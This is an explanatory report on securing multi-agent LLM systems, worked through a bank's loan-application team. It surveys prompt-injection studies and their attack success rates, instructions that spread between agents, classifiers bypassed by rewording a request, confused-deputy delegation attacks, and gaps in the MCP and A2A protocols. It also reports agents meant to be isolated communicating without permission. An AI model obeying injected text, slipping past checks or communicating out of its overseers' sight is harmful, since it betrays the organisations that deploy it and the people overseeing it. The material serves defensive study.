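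Paul and Nandy tested a wider range of attacks on six agents that analysed financial documents. They defined 14 types of attack in four categories and wrote 50 attack texts for each type. They tried these on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and reported the highest success rate among the three models. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. The table shows the success rate with each defence.

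| Defence | Attack in user's request | Attack in tool outputs | Attack in agents' messages | Attack on orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Checks at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
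| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first figure matches the average of the top row, weighted by the number of attack types in each category. The same calculation for the bottom row gives 3.2%, and Paul and Nandy do not explain the difference. Either way, the reduction is large, and no single defence reduced the rate nearly as much.

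Attacks in agents' messages succeeded less often than attacks in tool outputs, so the results don't clearly show that these models obey other agents more readily than outside text. The comparison is rough because the attack texts differed between categories. Still, the extra trust in other agents may come more from builders who leave internal messages unchecked than from the models.

The result for signed messages is surprisingly good. A digital signature proves which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, so it would stop an outsider from forging a message. But a research agent that has followed instructions on a hostile page would still sign its false report. It is also puzzling that the boundary checks, which covered every message between agents, did not reduce the success of attacks in those messages at all.

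### The October 2026 reports on trusted connections

In October 2026, news sites covered research on attacks that spread between agents through trusted connections using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP links"), describes malicious instructions that pass from one agent to the next as ordinary work requests.

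*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the same work, by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Five organisations had corrected the same error in their MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. The servers fetched addresses supplied by an agent without checking where they led, so anyone who could influence the agent could make a server contact the organisation's internal systems. The fixes support Mohiuddin's prediction that unrelated teams would make this mistake. However, the error affects the connection between an agent and a tool, so the fixes do not show one agent infecting another.

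The idea that an attack can spread between agents goes back to *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from 24 May, and *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin submitted in June to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft describes a possible route. A planted instruction reaches an agent, which uses a tool to contact an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first and negotiates with an outside service under its identity.

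Syed reports no test of this route in the draft and calls it an area for further analysis. The draft is an individual submission that the organisation has not endorsed, and it expires on 3 December 2026. The route is plausible, but Antipov's headline describes a risk raised in the draft as an established event. The experiments with self-copying instructions provide better evidence of spread.

### Checks at trust boundaries

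A trust boundary is a point where content passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted one and should be checked. The loan team has one where a web page enters the research agent's context, another where that agent's report reaches the risk agent, and another wherever an agent writes to shared memory. At each boundary, a program can check the format, limit the length and run a small classifier that looks for instructions in text that should contain only information.

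These checks sometimes block harmless text. Paul and Nandy's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies independently to each of the 15 messages in their typical workflow, about 29% of workflows would have at least one harmless message blocked. Checking and signing together added only a small delay of 0.225 seconds to a 4.8-second job, or 4.7%.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that checked whether each instruction in memory seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every memory that contained the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. But the attack's designers had not tried to evade the classifier, and attackers who know about a check can usually work around it. Qiao and colleagues, for example, blocked any output that contained a secret code, then obtained the code in all five attempts by asking for it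 in a different format.

Fixed sets of attacks make defences look stronger than they are. Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the limit of what common robustness tests could measure, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to a model trained to attack them.

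Attacks take more work to adapt to better models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* needed 4,002 trial jobs to find a working attack on GPT-5.6 Luna. It stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was getting past the first assistant about 20% of the time. Results with Luna had looked similar at a comparable stage, so the early stop does not show that Grok was immune.

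### Warnings and labels

The easiest defence is to warn the agents. In *Mind Viruses*, ideas did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. A warning was less effective when Qiao and colleagues tested a small Mistral model that read hidden instructions on a web page. The instructions changed its behaviour in 90% of trials without a warning and 64% with one. Telling the model exactly how to respond lowered the rate to 4%, which suggests that a specific procedure may work better than a general warning.

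Builders can also label each message with its origin. Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of every message, which reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The receiving model can still obey a message when a label identifies the sender. A method called marking, which inserts a special symbol into text from other agents, stopped every attack at first. After the researchers adapted the attack, 76% of attempts succeeded. Marking and name labels together stopped every attack the researchers tried, but they wrote those attacks by hand and did not search automatically for better ones.

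For the bank, the source of each claim is more useful than the name of the agent that sent it. "No debts, according to the applicant's website" gives the risk agent a reason to look for confirmation, while "no debts, according to the research agent" does not. A program should attach these source labels, since an agent that has obeyed an attacker could change them. However, summaries mix sources. If a summary is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source, most of the team's messages will soon count as untrusted, and a strict rule against acting on them would stop the team from working.

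### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning agent

A stronger approach prevents outside text from influencing which steps the system takes, however persuasively an attacker words it. One agent plans the work from the bank's instructions alone. Other agents read web pages and documents and return results, which the planner can pass to the next step but never reads.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a design of this kind called CaMeL, in which a special program interpreter enforces the separation. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some information can still leak through indirect channels.

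Isolation can also limit the harm after an agent has obeyed a malicious message. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what an agent's tools can access, stopped their attack completely, but the sandbox was switched off in all the public configurations they examined.

Strict separation would have made the bakery's application harder to handle. The decision agent asked for proof of the settlement because it had read about a rent dispute in a report based on a newspaper story. Under the stricter design, the planner could not have added a question in response to something unexpected on a web page, so it would have needed a rule in advance, such as "if the applicant has had a legal dispute, search for a record of its settlement".

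Separation also does not guarantee that the information is true. If the research agent returns "no debts", the planner will send that value to the risk agent as intended, even if it is false. The bank would still need to check it against a credit register or the repayments shown in the bakery's own statements.

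## Identity, permissions and delegated authority

One of the bank's agents needs permission to open a credit register so that it can check the bakery's debts. Permissions are fairly simple to manage when one person logs in to one system, but harder when a loan officer starts an orchestrator, which gives the job to the document agent, which asks another company's agent for a tax return. Each of these steps is a delegation: a person or agent passes a task to another agent, with or without the permissions the task needs.

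### What a receiving agent needs to know

Suppose the document agent receives the message "Please send the bakery's bank statements for the past year". It needs to know who sent the message, whom the sender is acting for, and whether the sender has a right to the statements. The bank may also have to prove all of this a year later.

Authentication establishes who sent a message. The sender signs the message with a private key, a secret number that only it holds, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A name in the text doesn't prove who sent the message, because anyone can write a name. The signature identifies the agent but not its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The research agent's signature is the same whether it is working for the bakery's loan officer or for a colleague with a different customer. Authorisation is the separate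 decision about what the sender may do, and an audit trail is the record that lets someone reconstruct that decision later.

Agents usually prove their identity or rights with a credential, a piece of data that other systems can check. Security standards call many credentials "tokens", which are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, argues that existing identity systems suit people and the service accounts that stand in for them. An agent may exist for a single task, change roles and act without anyone approving each step. An agent with a broad credential for a narrow task can pass every identity check and still access far more than the task requires.

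An agent's identity can also have several parts. A bank might recognise the accounting company that operates an agent without knowing whether someone has altered the agent's code. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures for the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. With separate signatures, an attacker who broke into the operator's systems could not pass off altered code as the developer's. The proposal is a design whose performance has not yet been tested.

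### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of a billing file in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. A program is a confused deputy when a requester induces it to use rights that the requester lacks.

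The loan team could make the same mistake. The research agent can search the web but cannot open bank records, while the document agent can open every customer's folder. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page makes the research agent ask the document agent for a rival bakery's accounts, claiming to need them for comparison. The request comes from another agent on the team and seems reasonable, so the document agent opens the rival's folder with its own credential. The file store receives a valid credential and releases the statements. Checking the research agent's signature would not have prevented this, because the research agent did send the request.

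A deputy such as the document agent is useful because it can do things that others can't. If the bank forbade it to do anything that the requester could not do itself, the rule would block even a legitimate question from the research agent about the bakery's own accounts, because the research agent cannot open any bank records.

A better solution is to tie access rights to each job. When the bakery applies, the bank issues a credential that permits reading the bakery's folder, and the document agent must use it instead of a general one. A request for the rival's accounts then fails at the file store, even if the document agent's model accepts it. Hardy recommended a similar approach, in which the requester hands over the necessary right along with the request. The compiler's user could not have done this for the billing file, because the user had no right to it.

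### How authority grows along a chain

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, give a basic rule for delegation, which can be written as:

D(A, B) ⊆ C(A)

Here C(A) is the set of rights that agent A originally has, and D(A, B) is the set it passes to agent B. Under the rule, an agent must not pass on rights it does not have.

Suppose a loan officer may read the files of 40 customers, and the document agent may read the files of all 10,000. A scanning agent may read or delete any file. The officer asks the document agent to make the bakery's statements searchable, and the document agent passes the job to the scanning agent. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the rights of the three parties, the result depends on how they combine:

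| How rights combine | Formula | What the officer's request can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses its own rights | R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ R₃ | Reading or deleting any of 10,000 customers' files |
| Each agent keeps only the rights that all earlier parties share | R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ | Reading 40 customers' files |
| The officer also limits the job to the bakery | The bakery's part of R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ | Reading one customer's files |

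Zheng and Zhang's rule alone does not produce the last row. The document agent has permission to read all 10,000 customers' files, so it could pass that entire permission to the scanning agent without breaking the rule. The bank must also limit each delegation to what the task needs.

An agent's authority can also grow over time. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the MCP standard for linking agents to tools, advises that an agent's software request only the permissions it needs. When a later operation needs another permission, the software should request it together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs for other operations. An agent that runs for weeks could therefore collect more permissions than any single task requires.

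A chain can also hide who was responsible. If the document agent opens the rival's folder with its own credential, the file store's log will contain the document agent's name, the time and the folder, but not the research agent that made the request or the loan officer who started the job. Someone could piece this together from the agents' own logs, but only if every agent kept one and labelled its entries with the same application number.

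### Credentials that cover one task

AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent has all the time, from authority that lasts for one task. In its example, an agent investigates a slow online checkout. The agent may read logs freely but needs approval to restart the payment service. It pauses and sends a request up the chain of agents to the engineer who started the job. The engineer approves, and the agent receives a credential for that restart only.

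AGNTCY's sample credential translates easily to the loan team:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The loan officer | Identifies the principal |
| Chain of agents | The document agent, acting for the orchestrator | Records the delegation |
| Key | The document agent's key | Prevents anyone without the private key from using a stolen copy |
| Task | The bakery's application | Prevents use for another applicant |
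| Action and resource | Read the bakery's statements | Prevents deletion or access to other files |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after the request | Limits later misuse |

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, even if nobody notices the theft. If a thief obtains a credential and any key needed to use it at a random point in the credential's life, a 30-minute credential will have 15 minutes left on average, while a 90-day one will have 45 days. The bank may still need a way to revoke credentials early, for instance if the bakery withdraws its application.

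AGNTCY's tools do not yet issue credentials like this. Administrators can currently list the tools an agent may use and mark some as needing approval. The software checks the list at every call, so a change can take effect immediately. However, permission to use a file-reading tool does not restrict the agent to one customer's files for one application.

Even a task credential can't enforce the purpose of a task. A file store can't check a request against an instruction written in ordinary prose, such as "Find out whether the bakery can repay." AGNTCY therefore recommends showing the approver both the original objective and the specific action. This depends on people reading the requests, and an officer who receives dozens a day may start approving them without reading them.

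Rules about what agents may do also need working technical enforcement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another without permission. A bank that relies on keeping its agents isolated therefore has to test whether the isolation works.

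### When agents belong to different organisations

Inside the bank, one department can issue every credential and read every log. That is no longer possible when the bakery's accountant sends tax returns through its own agent and a credit bureau's agent answers questions about debts. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, describe what can go wrong when agents have different owners. This table applies their seven challenges to the loan application:

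| Challenge | Possible case |
|---|---|
| Agents join without vetting | The accountant replaces its agent halfway through the application |
| Collusion | The applicant's agent and a valuer's agent agree on an inflated figure |
| Conflicting incentives | The applicant's agent leaves out an unfavourable account |
| Drift through shared learning | Partners' feedback teaches the bank's agent to favour quick approvals |
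| Lost provenance | Nobody can tell which company introduced a false revenue figure |
| Leaks through combined answers | Two harmless answers together reveal a customer's debt |
| Privacy without proof of integrity | The bank can't tell whether the applicant altered a private service's result |

Ko and colleagues urge the field to pause large-scale deployment until it has security measures for all seven problems. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, so it does not show how often these problems occur or which are most serious.

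Responsibility is especially hard to assign when there is no record of where information came from. The accountant and the bank keep separate logs, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing everything. Ko and colleagues add that a model mixes its inputs internally, so a piece of information loses any label showing its source. The bank can partly solve this by recording every message that enters an agent's context, then running the agent again without the accountant's message to see whether the decision changes. But it can do this only for its own agents, so it could trace a false figure to the accountant's agent but not to anything before that.

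One of their proposed measures is the share of events that people can trace from start to finish. They suggest, as an example, stopping the system if a measure falls below 0.9. Even 0.9 may be too low for individual hand-offs. If applications pass through five hand-offs, each with an independent 90% chance of leaving a usable record, only about 59% (0.9⁵) will have a complete trail.

Checking each request separately can fail to prevent leaks that come from combining answers. In Ko and colleagues' example, a contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department and its personnel agent for the name of the best-paid employee. Each answer may be acceptable alone, but together they reveal one person's salary. This could happen even when one company owns both agents, but it is harder to prevent when the agents have different owners, because nobody sees all the questions.

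Privacy can also make it harder to verify a result. Ko and colleagues imagine a medical service whose agents process a patient's encrypted data and return a prescription that only the patient can read. The patient could change the dose before sending the prescription to a pharmacy, and the service could not confirm the original dose because it never saw the text. The cryptographic methods that might solve this are still too slow for everyday use.

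Even basic identification takes more work across organisations. If each of the bank's four agents must be registered separately with ten partners, the bank needs 40 registrations, each with its own secret to protect. AGNTCY describes a draft standard that avoids this by using a web address as the agent's identifier. A partner can get the agent's public keys from that address and check its signature without prior registration. MCP already recommends this method. The method shows which organisation controls the address, but each partner still has to decide whether to trust that organisation.

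### Protocol analyses and the current rules

Two analyses from 2026 examined whether agent protocols handle these problems. Both covered MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents give one another tasks. In A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a self-description with its name, skills and address.

Zheng and Zhang turned the specifications of five protocols into formal models. A program then checked every possible sequence of steps in a system of two or three agents against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. Many of them reflect omissions in a specification, so they show what a protocol allows, not necessarily what any product does. The paper cites the November 2024 version of MCP, which has changed since.

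The table compares the main findings with version 1.0 of A2A and the July 2026 revision of MCP. In these documents, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option.

| Finding | Current rule |
|---|---|
| A2A does not require signed agent cards | Agents may sign their cards, and recipients should check a signature before trusting a card |
| A2A does not require agents to revoke credentials | Agents should have a way to revoke credentials |
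| A2A does not require audit trails | Agents should keep audit trails for sensitive operations |
| A2A does not limit delegated rights | Agents can pause to ask for authorisation, but the protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers |
| MCP does not revoke credentials when a session closes | MCP no longer has sessions at the protocol level, and credentials should be short-lived |
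| Chained MCP servers can forward credentials | Servers must reject credentials issued for others and must not pass on those they receive |

The finding that card signing is optional still holds, but signing would solve only part of the problem. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered a card, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind it. Version 1.0 of A2A recommends both revocation and audit, so Zheng and Zhang go too far in calling these obligations unspecified. But a bank can't assume that a partner's agent has either just because it complies with A2A.

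Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions as a major change, so the original finding about MCP sessions is out of date. The underlying problem remains if a credential stays valid after the work is finished. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials but does not require them, and it does not require audit trails.

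The ban on forwarding credentials is an improvement, but authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that support it over the web "should" follow the specification, which is only a recommendation. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July revision as making fixes for confused-deputy failures non-negotiable, but this holds only for servers that follow the specification. Even with the ban, some confused-deputy failures remain possible, because a server that can't forward the requester's credential may contact the next system with its own, which may carry broader rights.

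The other analysis, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), identifies 12 risks, including credentials that remain valid after an update. It rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them, so a likely problem (3) with a moderate impact (2) scores 6 and counts as high risk. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement of the designs, since there was little data on actual incidents.

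Anbiaee and colleagues also criticise A2A for setting no strict expiry times and for credentials that typically grant more than a task needs. Version 1.0 partly addresses the second criticism by letting a card list the permissions each skill requires. However, AGNTCY points out that requests have no standard field for naming the skill they invoke. The receiving agent has to work this out from ordinary prose, so a conventional program can't check the request against a list of permitted operations before the agent's model reads it. AGNTCY proposes adding such a field. The receiving agent would have to treat it only as a limit on existing rights, because otherwise a sender could gain rights by claiming them.

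### Gaps between protocols

Some weaknesses appear only when a bank combines protocols. Suppose its tool system requires a loan officer's approval before any agent exports customer records. An agent then sends an export request through A2A to a bridge, a program that passes requests between systems using different protocols. If the bridge has its own credential and no approval step, it can export the records without the officer's knowledge. Zheng and Zhang identify this kind of bypass as another confused deputy problem.

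They modelled five such combinations and checked 21 security properties, of which 20 failed. None of these failures could be detected by studying one protocol at a time, partly because they defined many of the properties in terms of a bridge that does not exist in a model of a single protocol. They are withholding the full attack sequences and the tests on real software until developers have had time to respond. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how many working systems are vulnerable, but it shows that two protocols' rules do not automatically protect the connection between them.

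MCP bans servers from forwarding credentials, which addresses one of the failures, where a credential travels along a chain of servers. The ban does not determine whether an approval in one protocol counts in another. AGNTCY notes that the same request for approval could appear as "input required" in an MCP extension and "authorisation required" in A2A, and developers have not yet agreed how to connect the two.

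Until they do, the bank has to set its own rules for the bridge. It could give the bridge no standing rights and make it exchange each incoming task credential for a new one that grants no additional access. The bridge should also record the application number on both sides. The bank can test the whole route by sending a request for the rival bakery's accounts and checking that the file store refuses it.

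## What a communication protocol between agents has to settle

Agents with the right permissions can still misunderstand each other. Suppose the bakery offers its new oven as security for the loan, and the bank's decision agent asks an outside valuation agent what the oven is worth. The answer is "$38,000". A protocol for such exchanges has to settle four questions:

| Question | How the exchange could fail |
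|---|---|
| Does the message arrive? | The connection drops and the bank never gets the answer |
| Can the receiver parse it, or split it into the parts its software expects? | The bank's program needs a number and gets "thirty-eight thousand" |
| Does the receiver understand it as the sender meant it? | The valuer gives the price of a new oven, and the bank takes it for the price in a quick sale |
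| What does it commit the sender to? | The bank lends against the figure, and the valuer's owner later calls it a rough guess |

Software can immediately detect a lost message or a malformed number, but it can't easily detect that two agents mean different things by "worth". Perhaps no one will ask what the valuer promised until the bakery stops paying.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compares how 18 agent protocols handle delivery, format and meaning. Most of them handle delivery and format well but do much less about meaning. In the paper's example, an agent receives and correctly parses a request to book a flight to Springfield, but still doesn't know whether to book the one in Illinois or Massachusetts. The survey has no separate category for commitment, which was a central concern of older research on agents.

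### Announcing a task and taking bids

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can share work without a central controller. A computer with a task to assign is that task's manager, and a computer that takes it on is a contractor. Any computer can take either role, or both at once for different tasks.

In the loan example, the decision agent would be the manager. It first sends an announcement with four slots. The first slot briefly describes the task, which is to estimate what the oven would sell for. The second specifies who may bid, perhaps only agents with access to sales records for catering equipment. The third lists what a bid must contain, such as the valuer's method and delivery date, and the fourth gives the deadline for bids.

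Eligible agents compare this announcement with others they have received, and those that are free may bid. One valuer offers an estimate from auction records by Wednesday, and another offers to study photographs by Friday. A bid can also list what the bidder would need, such as the oven's model number. The decision agent awards the task to the first valuer and includes the model number. It can make the award before the bidding deadline if a bid is good enough. The valuer may send an interim report with a few comparable sales, followed by a final report with its estimate. The decision agent can end the contract early, which also ends any subcontracts.

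Both sides choose a partner, and their criteria can differ. Smith simulated a vehicle-tracking network in which computers without sensors, called managers, needed others to supply readings. The managers looked for sensors spread across their area, while each sensor computer looked for the nearest manager.

Bids were binding, so a computer with several open bids could win several tasks at once and had to queue them. Smith considered letting winners refuse, but this would have added at least one message to every transaction. A manager could also skip the bidding and award a task directly, in which case the chosen computer could refuse and give a reason. Smith kept this refusal separate from the notice that a message had not arrived correctly, so a manager could tell the two apart.

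If nobody bids, the manager can ask for immediate replies. Agents then report whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. The bank could wait for busy valuers, but if every valuer is ineligible, it would have to relax its conditions.

Bidding takes more messages than asking one agent directly. If the bank sends its announcement to 20 valuers and three bid, the job takes 20 announcements, three bids, an award and a report, or 25 messages. A direct award takes an award, an acceptance and a report, or three messages.

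Contract Net specifies the slots in a message, but its users have to define what goes into them. Two valuers could both bid to estimate "resale value" and mean different things by it. Smith's computers also had no reason to break a binding bid because they belonged to one system, but agents with different owners may have a reason to.

### Messages defined by beliefs

Researchers later tried to define the meaning of messages more exactly. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which grew out of a US military research programme, labelled each message with its purpose, such as "ask" or "tell". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published a similar standard, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). Both defined messages by the agents' beliefs and intentions, as Predoaia, Vu and colleagues explain in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent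 Coordination* (2026).

Under such a definition, the valuer may tell the bank that the oven is worth $38,000 only if it believes this and intends the bank to believe it too. If every agent follows the rule, the bank learns what the valuer believes. Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA based its standard, also required the sender to establish that the receiver did not already believe the statement. An agent therefore couldn't confirm a price that both sides had already agreed, although people often do this to close a deal.

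In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that outsiders cannot check whether an agent follows such rules. Many programs have no list of beliefs for an auditor to read, and two programs with identical lists may act so differently that it would be odd to say they believe the same things. If the valuer's figure turns out to be wrong, the bank can't tell whether the valuer broke the rule against insincere statements or made an honest mistake. Singh also pointed out that nobody can assume sincerity in a negotiation.

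His objection applies at least as strongly to language models. A model may value the same oven at $38,000 or $45,000 depending on how the bank words the question, and neither answer is clearly the one it believes.

### Public commitments

Singh proposed to define messages by the public commitments they create. Researchers often write a commitment in this form:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, promise)

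The debtor owes the creditor the promise once the condition is met. Suppose the bank's agent offers the bakery's agent a loan at 8% interest and keeps the offer open until Friday. This creates:

C(bank, bakery, the bakery accepts by Friday, the bank lends at 8%)

If the bakery doesn't reply by Friday, the commitment lapses. If it accepts on Wednesday, the bank owes it the loan, and lending at 8% discharges the commitment. If the bank demands 9% instead, it has broken the commitment, whatever its agent believed or intended when it made the offer. An auditor can establish all this from the messages, their dates and the loan contract. Companies can also build their agents however they like, because the rules apply only to what the agents do in public.

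Statements of fact are harder to treat this way, because a valuer's promise that an oven is worth $38,000 does not make it so. The rules could instead commit the valuer to supply its comparable sales on request, or to correct the figure within a day of finding an error. Both duties can be checked, though a valuer could fulfil them and still be wrong about the oven's value.

Neither approach became a common language for agents. KQML split into dialects, so agents from different projects could not communicate. Labrou, Finin and Peng, in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, complained that arguments over meaning had drawn attention away from practical issues. Yuan and colleagues add that the older languages depended on ontologies, handmade lists of concepts and their relations, which were laborious to maintain and too rigid for open-ended work.

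### Connecting agents to tools and to one another

The two best-known protocols for language-model agents started from practical problems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects them to other agents. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends using both, since a tool usually has well-defined inputs and outputs.

An MCP server lists its tools with each one's name, description and accepted inputs. To use a tool, the agent's software sends the tool's name and the inputs, for example "search" and "otters". In the protocol's July revision, every request carries the information that the software and server previously exchanged when they opened a session (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

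If a job has several steps, the server can issue an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in later requests. A server can also request input it needs to finish. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a preview of the revision, gives the example "Delete 3 files?" The agent's software gets the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached.

Ghumare describes A2A as a standard for agent cards, messages, tasks and artifacts. An agent card is an agent's description of itself, including how to log in. A message can contain text, files, links or structured data. A task is a piece of work with its own number and status, and an artifact is what the task produces. A2A treats agents as opaque, which means they don't have to reveal their tools, memory or plans to each other.

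### One valuation in plain words

The bank's decision agent fetches the valuer's card from a fixed address on the valuer's website. The card lists "values catering equipment" as a skill. The decision agent sends a message asking how much the bank could get for the oven if it had to sell it, and attaches the invoice.

The valuation agent could answer immediately with a message, but it needs time, so it creates a task and returns the task's number. The task's status is "submitted" at first and then "working". The invoice doesn't show whether the oven runs on gas or electricity, so the valuation agent changes the status to "input required" and asks the decision agent, which answers under the same task number.

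Next, the valuation agent uses MCP to search a database of auction results. The database's server has listed a search tool that accepts an equipment type and a date range and returns a list of sales. The bank sees none of this. The valuation agent attaches a one-page valuation of $38,000 as an artifact and marks the task "completed".

The task could also have paused to wait for authorisation, or ended as failed, cancelled or rejected. A ninth status, "unspecified", covers unknown cases. Once a task has ended, A2A treats any further message to it as an error, so the decision agent has to start a new task to check whether the figure includes the cost of removing the oven.

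The two protocols handled delivery and format well here, and the pause cleared up one ambiguity because the valuation agent noticed it. Neither agent noticed that an oven sold at auction within a week might fetch much less than one sold privately over six months. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "completed" to mean that the task has finished successfully, which doesn't establish whether the valuer's owner stands behind the figure, or for how long.

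A2A has no bidding stage either. A card describes what an agent does in general, while a Contract Net bid is an offer to do one particular job. The bank could ask several valuers for quotes in ordinary messages, but it would have to decide what counts as a quote and whether a quote is binding.

### Building the same team with each protocol

Developers can also connect agents through MCP by presenting each agent as a tool. Predoaia and colleagues built the same team of four agents both ways to compare the results. One agent turned a written description, such as one of a library with books and authors, into a formal software model. A second checked the model's syntax, a third checked that the model matched the description, and a fourth coordinated the others.

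| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Types of coordination feature used | 4 | 10 |
| Steps each time one agent delegates to another | 2 | 6 |

Both versions worked, but the A2A version needed 51% more code, though it also tracked each task and reported its progress. These results come from one team's programs for one fixed workflow, so they give only a rough idea of the difference in effort.

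The researchers concluded from the specifications that only A2A has built-in support for conversations with several turns. They did not test this, because their own agents never asked for clarification. MCP's July revision, which came out at about the same time, narrows the difference. A server can now respond with a request for missing information, and an official extension lets it return a task that the agent can check, update or cancel. Developers still have to write their own code to track a longer conversation.

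### Versions, owners and mergers

Papers on these protocols go out of date quickly and sometimes disagree on basic facts. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, according to the company's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) wrongly dates the donation to 2026.

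They also analyse IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) as a separate protocol. ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The survey by Yuan and colleagues covers two other protocols called ACP, from AGNTCY and AgentUnion, so a finding about "ACP" may not concern IBM's design. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, putting it under the same organisation as MCP.

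Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026. Ghumare warns that nearly all guides from 2025, including his own, now get the format's details wrong. If a request doesn't state its version, the receiver must assume version 0.3. An agent that supports only version 1.0 will then reject the request, even if its model could have understood the text.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) shows that A2A has wide backing, though an organisation can support a standard without using it much. Some large companies do use it. Huawei's assistant Celia, for example, uses it to communicate with agents inside other companies' apps. MCP's official software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, but that figure overstates the number of users because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

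### What these protocols cannot express

Yuan and colleagues rated each protocol's support for clarifying a request, keeping a shared context and verifying that a result is what the sender wanted. The table shows five of the 18 protocols. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is designed to let agents find and contact one another without a central registry, and Agora lets agents negotiate their own formats.

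| Protocol | Clarification | Shared context | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| IBM's ACP | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| ANP | Little or none | Explicit | Explicit |
| A2A | Explicit | Explicit | Partial |
| Agora | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

These ratings are judgements based mainly on the specifications, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often agents misunderstood each other. MCP's clarification rating seems harsh, because its servers can ask for a missing detail. However, MCP has no procedure for two agents to discover that they use a word differently. When a protocol lacks such a procedure, developers add their own rules in prompts and connecting code. Those rules are hard to maintain, and another company's agents won't have them.

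Kang and Diponegoro checked whether MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004 (a proposal for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain) have rules for group decisions. They looked for rules on six matters: membership, debate, voting, recording dissent, referring decisions to people, and reconstructing a decision afterwards. They gave two points for full support and one for partial support, and no protocol scored more than 2 out of 12. None had any rules for voting, recording dissent or referring decisions to people.

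In one example, five agents decide whether a computer system meets a company's rules. One joins as an official sceptic and challenges a claim because nobody has shown that the system encrypts stored data. Another casts a secret vote of −0.6, meaning fairly strong opposition. Existing protocols can carry these messages but don't define what they mean. Nothing in A2A requires software to keep the vote open until enough agents have taken part, or to mention the objection in the final report.

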